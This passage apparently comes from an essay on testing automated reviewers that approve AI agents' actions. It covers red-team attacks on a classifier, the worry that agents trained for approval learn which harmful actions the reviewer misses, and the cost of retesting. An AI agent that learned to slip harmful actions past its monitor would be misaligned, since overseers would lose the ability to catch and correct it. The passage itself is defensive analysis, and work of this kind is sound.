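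It also matters who runs the tests. Apollo's second set of attacks was convincing because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. A good score means less once a company has used the test to make improvements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit when an agent's work is approved, and the same rule makes sense for people who test an automated reviewer.

Training agents against an automated reviewer can make the reviewer less reliable. If a company rewards its agents for getting actions approved, they may learn to avoid harmful actions, or they may learn which harmful actions the reviewer misses. Mitchell and colleagues describe this danger for human overseers. If tired people approve any confident summary, agents trained on those approvals will learn to write confident summaries. An agent can practice against an automated reviewer millions of times. A company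 that uses a reviewer in training therefore needs a different reviewer, or people, to judge the trained agents.

Test results also go out of date. Anthropic changed its classifier between March and August, and the models that act as agents change every few months. A bank that tested its automated reviewer in March can't assume the same miss rate applies to the agent it installs in September. If each round of testing takes 25 hours of expert time and the bank updates a model every month, it needs about 300 hours a year to keep its figures current.
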